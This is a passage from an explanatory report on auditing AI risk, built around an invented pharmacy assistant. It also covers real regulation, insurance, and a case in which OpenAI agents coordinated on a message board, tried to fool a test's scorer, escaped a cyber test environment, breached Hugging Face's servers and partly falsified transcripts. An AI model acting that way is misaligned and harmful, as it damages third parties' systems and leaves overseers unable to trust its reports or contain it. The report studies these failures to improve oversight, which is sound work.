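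| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, which went down | Took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

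Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. By OpenAI's account, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They went from controlling one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

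Neither assessment had estimated the chance of such an event. METR gave no probability that agents would escape a test, and OpenAI's list of its six most important findings doesn't include one. Both assessments also examined GPT-5.6 models, but the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, did most of the attacking. GPT-5.6 agents took part, and one repeated an existing attack on a Hugging Face server but couldn't get much further. The attack shows that a reader would have been wrong to treat OpenAI's finding about what GPT-5.6 Sol could do alone as a limit on what OpenAI's agents could do together, but it doesn't prove that the finding itself was wrong.

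Testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of danger. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. A small test can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a way to contact the others. A test of 1,000 isolated agents would include no such agent about 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a group of 30,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such agent. Joining was common once the board existed. Of 533 agents that had been active on it for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

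The test also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more than its customers can buy. A rate measured under these conditions would overstate the rate in ordinary use, but a test with only solvable tasks and short runs might have missed the behaviour.

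The attack weakens METR's argument for reassurance without refuting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The monitoring produced alerts, but the leaders responsible for responding didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. On the other hand, the agents wrote very openly about their cheating. OpenAI says the automatic reviewer it offers to Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. That suggests good sensitivity, but OpenAI chose the runs after it knew about the attack, and those runs can't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in normal work.

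Some of the evidence was also unreliable. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained records that the agents had partly falsified. The cases they found were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people, but the researchers can't rule out having missed others. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different records. An auditor who counts failures from transcripts should check the transcripts against records that the tested system can't access, because falsified transcripts would make the count too low.

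### Tests that cause harm

Testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached real organisations during tests, and the following month the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in its own tests.

A model can reach real systems during a test without a clever escape. OpenAI describes a test by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, in which OpenAI's models had to find hidden information in a simulated environment. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model attacked the real one, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

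The auditor should count this risk among the audit's downsides. If one run in 1,000 reaches a real system, a test of 2,000 runs will reach one twice on average. A second barrier helps if it fails independently of the first. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 runs would then both fail in the same run once in 10,000. But at OpenAI the agents repeatedly got past their restrictions through the same software store, so treating the barriers as independent would have greatly underestimated the risk. The pharmacy's auditor has an easier job, but still needs to make sure that the unfiltered copy of the assistant can't message customers or change prescriptions.

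### Updating an estimate from incidents

After release, the chain can use reported injuries to correct its forecast. Suppose the auditor's belief about the monthly number of injuries averages 7.8, with a 95 per cent range of 0.2 to 29. An exponential distribution has this shape, and Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for updating it:

new average = (1 + injuries reported) / (1/7.8 + months observed × share of injuries reported)

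If the chain hears of one injury in three months and is sure that customers report every injury, the new estimate is 2/(0.128 + 3), or about 0.6 a month. If customers report only one injury in ten, three months of reports are worth 0.3 months of complete records, and the estimate is 2/(0.128 + 0.3), or about 4.7 a month. If they report one in 50, it is about 10.6, which is higher than the original estimate. The same report can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the share of injuries that customers report. The chain doesn't know that share, but it could estimate it by calling a random sample of customers and asking whether anything went wrong.

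For the most capable models, the share of incidents that becomes public is even less certain. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, and much of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI's later investigation. Companies that look harder for incidents after a scandal will find more, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that incidents have become more common.

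Unknown usage totals are as serious a problem as missing reports. Three incidents in 10,000 test runs is a rate 1,000 times higher than three in ten million. Even for the Hugging Face attack, the published total is only "tens of thousands" of agents. The 700 agents that joined the attack were about 3.5 per cent of the total if it was 20,000, and about 0.8 per cent if it was 90,000. Neither percentage is a good forecast for the next test, because the agents influenced one another, which makes the attack closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

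An investigation can improve a risk model even when it can't supply a rate. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish which models and safeguards were involved in an incident, whether the models deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but at Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had six days and no mandate to study the training. OpenAI's review found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. A modeller can use that finding to add a scenario with no human attacker and to treat agents' failures as connected instead of independent.

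### When an audit result expires

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of checks. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a system's settings.

For the pharmacy, a workable rule is to treat the result as valid until 31 March 2027, when the period in the claim ends, or until a condition it depends on no longer holds, whichever comes first. If a condition no longer holds, the auditor reruns the tests that depended on it.

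| What has changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The model | The random sample, the red teaming and the check of the judge's error rates |
| The instructions or filters | The same tests, starting with the old questions on both versions |
| The drug database or customer profiles | Tests of what the components pass to one another, then a fresh random sample |
| The mix of customers or questions | The weighting, with extra conversations on any topic that has grown |
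| Attack methods, or the tools and time available to attackers | The red teaming, with the new methods and larger budgets |
| A serious incident that the audit didn't foresee | The risk model, and any test that should have caught the problem |

Fixing the known fault isn't enough to make an expired result valid again. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about when it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents found another way out of the test environment the next day. The failed condition was that the environment kept agents off the internet, so the whole environment needed to be tested again, preferably with agents as capable and numerous as those it had to contain.

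Rerunning a test also takes time, because 30,000 clean conversations with release 3.2 are not direct evidence about release 3.3, and the chain would have to collect new ones. It could give release 3.3 to 5 per cent of its customers, who would produce 30,000 conversations in about 18 days. If the release gave dangerous advice in 0.78 per cent of conversations, pharmacists reading them as they came in would find the first case after about 130 on average, and the chain could withdraw the release that day.

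## Using audit estimates in release, regulation and insurance

The invented pharmacy chain's managers didn't take part in the audit, so a bare figure of eight injuries a month could easily mislead them. They might apply it to release 3.3, or mistake it for a count of real patients. The auditor can prevent this by reporting each finding with the conditions under which it holds.

| Item | Entry for the invented pharmacy assistant |
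|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 January to 31 March 2027, release 3.2 gives dangerous dosage advice in no more than 1 in 10,000 of the conversations that customers start |
| Conclusion | Not supported. The best estimate is 78 times the limit, but the test can't rule out a rate below it |
| System tested | Release 3.2: the developer's model with the chain's instructions, filters, customer profiles and drug database |
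| Access | Conversation logs, instructions, filter settings, a copy without filters and private interviews with pharmacists; no training records |
| Assurance level | Comparable to AAL-1, because the auditor took the chain's word that the logs were complete |
| Method | A judge scored 2,000 randomly sampled conversations, 500 conversations labelled by pharmacists gave its error rates, and a red team looked for rarer failures |
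| Dangerous conversations | About 7,800 a month (range 36 to 15,000) |
| Injuries | About 8 a month (range 0 to 40), or 156 if one dangerous conversation in 50 ends in an injury |
| Untested assumptions | 5 per cent of customers act on dangerous advice, and 2 per cent of those suffer an injury; the judge errs as often on the logs as on the labelled conversations; the developer keeps its promise not to change the model |
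| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, filters, database or mix of questions changes |

The simulated range for the number of dangerous conversations started at zero. The auditor raised the lower end to 36 because a pharmacist had confirmed 36 such conversations in one month's logs, all caused by the mix-up between pounds and kilograms.

The entry names the exact system because, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn, a similar architecture isn't enough to justify applying one model's result to another.

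The managers can also use the list of assumptions to decide what to check next. Pharmacists could read the 24 conversations the judge flagged in an afternoon. If they confirmed two as dangerous, the auditor could reject the claim, because a system exactly at the limit would produce two or more in fewer than 2 per cent of samples of 2,000. If they confirmed none, the upper end of the range would fall from 15,000 dangerous conversations a month to about 1,700.

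### Release now or add a pharmacist check

For the quarter that begins in January, the chain can either release the assistant as it is or have a pharmacist approve every answer about a dose. One conversation in ten is about a dose, so pharmacists would check 100,000 a month. At a minute each, that would take about ten pharmacists working full-time.

Assume that the pharmacists catch 90 per cent of the dangerous advice. Assume also that 2,000 customers a month get tired of waiting, and that one in 1,000 of those guesses a dose and suffers an injury. The delay then causes two injuries a month, and the expected totals are:

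release now: 7.8 injuries a month

pharmacist check: 0.1 × 7.8 + 2 ≈ 2.8 injuries a month

The managers should also compare the options under less likely assumptions.

| Assumption | Injuries a month, release now | Injuries a month, pharmacist check |
|---|---|---|
| 36 dangerous conversations, 1 in 1,000 ending in injury | 0.04 | 2 |
| Best estimate | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Top of the simulated range | 40 | 6 |
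| 15,000 dangerous conversations, 1 in 50 ending in injury | 300 | 32 |

The check lowers both the expected harm and the worst plausible harm. It does more harm than good only if the unchecked assistant would injure fewer than about 2.2 people a month, because below that rate the delay causes more injuries than the pharmacists prevent. The managers therefore don't have to settle whether the true number is 8 or 40. The check would still be the better choice if pharmacists began to approve answers without reading them properly and caught only half of the dangerous ones. The total would then be 5.9 injuries a month.

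The two criteria can disagree. Suppose 10,000 customers gave up waiting instead of 2,000. The delay would then cause ten injuries a month. Adding the check would have a higher expected total than releasing now, 10.8 against 7.8, but a lower worst plausible total, 40 against 300. A manager would therefore release the assistant now to minimize the average, but add the check to guard against the worst case.

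The chain has good reason to give the worst case extra weight, because an error in the estimated average doesn't even out over time. With the check in place, pharmacists would count the dangerous answers, so the chain could run the check for a month and then decide again with much better evidence. By the best estimate, neither option meets the limit of two injuries a month, so the chain would also have to shorten the wait.

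### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The chain's limit of two injuries a month is a risk threshold, which is a limit on harm. Whether the chain stays within it depends on everything that changes the expected harm, including the number of customers and the pharmacist check. A capability threshold instead limits what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or what safeguards are in place.

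In the invented ransomware scenario, criminals with access to a model caused $79 million more damage a year than they would have without it. Suppose a regulator allowed up to $50 million of extra damage a year. If the developer let only vetted customers use the model and this halved the extra damage to $39.5 million, the model would pass, although it was as capable as before. Under a capability threshold, the restriction would not change the model's rating.

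According to Murray and colleagues, the leading AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, attach safeguards to each threshold and test whether a model has reached it. None of these steps measures the risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes the usual process as assessing capabilities and then assessing the safeguards.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model could reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The rating is useful because it triggers precautions before anyone has been hurt. But it doesn't depend on how many criminals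 can access those abilities, so nobody can derive an expected number of attacks from it.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a risk estimate because they cover safeguards as well as abilities, but their conclusions tend to be in words rather than numbers. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. One reader might take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

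Aviation uses a number. Murray and colleagues cite the limit that the US Federal Aviation Administration applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Such a failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. European guidance on the same limit explains its origin. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gives one in ten million. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

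1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

No aircraft manufacturer could show by flying that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, because by the 3/n rule that would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers can't yet do the same with much confidence, because they don't have reliable failure rates for the parts and the parts often don't fail independently. For example, OpenAI's agents got past several restrictions through one software store.

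A developer could still derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support statements such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we are 90 per cent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". X would then be the capability threshold, and $1 billion a year would be the limit on harm. The estimates used to set X would still be guesses, but other people could inspect them.

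### What the law requires of an audit

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including those from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The estimate can be a number, a cell in a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". Companies must use tiers of model capability to define how much risk they will accept, and may add risk estimates to those tiers.

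The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

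Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of the most advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it deviated, how good its internal controls are, and what it should improve. The auditor must also describe its own methods and its procedures for conflicts of interest. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, and must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

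Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't specify a probability, and an auditor can complete the required report without estimating whether the chance of such an incident is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

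Each developer also writes its own safety framework and sets its own risk thresholds, so a company that chose lax thresholds and kept to them might get a favourable audit. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), however, Cooley, another law firm, thinks companies will have to substantiate their judgements about safety and demonstrate that their safeguards work. The outcome will probably depend on what auditors accept as substantial compliance.

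Cooley also warns companies that regulators and opponents in court could use the findings as evidence, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. This risk gives companies a reason to prefer vague reports, and the fines do little to offset it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

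In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors but don't require audits. Senate Bill 813 sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency convenes working groups on safety standards and sets requirements for independent verification organisations, covering their expertise, methods and independence. The agency has until January 2028 to certify these organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on both bills.

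Neither bill requires a risk estimate, and much depends on standards that nobody has written yet. For example, California's standards will have to settle whether an investigation like METR's into the Hugging Face attack counts as independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the bill's author, reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigators' AI agents also ran on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

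Cooley describes New York's RAISE Act as a law about safety frameworks, disclosure, risk assessments and incident reports, like California's main law on advanced models, Senate Bill 53. The RAISE Act doesn't require an audit or a probability estimate. New York City's hiring law requires an impact ratio, but that measures a difference between groups, not the resulting harm.

### The White House accord

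On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models and controls what they can access, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or testing method, or require a risk estimate.

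In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's example is an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

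Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business and could shut out some smaller rivals. The criticism is still right, because the companies under audit will have a large say in what the audit requires. Business Standard confirms that they have yet to set the standards and will do so in regular meetings with one another. Desai's proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews, deserves more caution. A firm can be good at checking internal controls but know little about how a model deceives its testers, and Desai accepts that neither kind of expertise is enough alone.

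### What an insurer can do with an audit

An insurer needs the cost of a claim and the auditor's estimate of injuries. Suppose each injury costs the pharmacy chain $20,000. The best estimate of 7.8 injuries a month then gives an expected annual loss of about $1.9 million, and the top of the simulated range, 40 a month, gives $9.6 million.

The insurer also charges for uncertainty, since it would lose heavily if the higher figure were right. Suppose it adds a quarter of the difference between the two figures, which makes the annual premium about $3.8 million before the insurer's own costs. If more testing lowered the top of the range to 20 injuries a month and left the best estimate unchanged, the chain's premium would fall by $1.2 million, to about $2.6 million, even though the assistant was no safer.

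Munich Re, a German insurer, has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and its specialists already assess a client's system before insuring it. Other insurers avoid the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

Insurers can price car insurance from millions of past claims, but they have little comparable history for AI. Murray and colleagues report that data on harm directly linked to AI systems is scarce, and the existing claims involve models that companies have since replaced. Insurers therefore have to rely on test results to estimate the chance that a failure leads to an injury, which is where those results are weakest.

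Certification is meant to make those results comparable. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC, a company that combines AI standards with insurance, and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests suit an annual insurance policy much better than a single audit, because the model may change several times before the policy ends.

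Insurers will need data from many claims to find out whether certified systems are cheaper to insure. If 2 per cent of uncertified companies and 1 per cent of certified ones made a claim each year, an insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year.

If an insurer's clients share a model, the insurer can estimate its average loss correctly and still underestimate the chance of a very large one. Suppose it covers 50 pharmacy chains, each with a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million loss in a year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance that they reach $50 million is about 1 in 300. If all 50 chains use the same model and the losses would come from a single faulty update that affects them all, the insurer has a 1 in 50 chance of losing $500 million. An audit of one chain can't reveal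 this, so the insurer has to ask every client which model it uses and limit how many depend on the same one.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit reduces harm only if someone acts on the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how often companies visibly do so. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identifies 1,120 separate findings about the most advanced models. It classes 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

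The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. Of the 179 findings that met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no such response.

The 86 per cent may include warnings about faults that companies repaired quietly, because they didn't want to admit the fault or help attackers who are still using the old version. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 warnings, the share without any response would be 43 per cent. Deciding whether a response is proportionate also takes judgement, and another team might classify some responses differently. But outsiders can't confirm quiet repairs, so the 86 per cent is the relevant figure for anyone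 who has to rely on published evidence, such as a customer or an insurer.

Governments did little more in public. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The Belfer Center's researchers compared evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, repairing the fault and verifying the repair. The White House accord makes a board committee responsible for repairs, which could help, though outsiders would still depend on what each company chose to publish. The invented pharmacy chain can do better if the auditor's entry also names the manager who must respond, the deadline for fixing the mix-up between pounds and kilograms, and the test the auditor will run afterwards.
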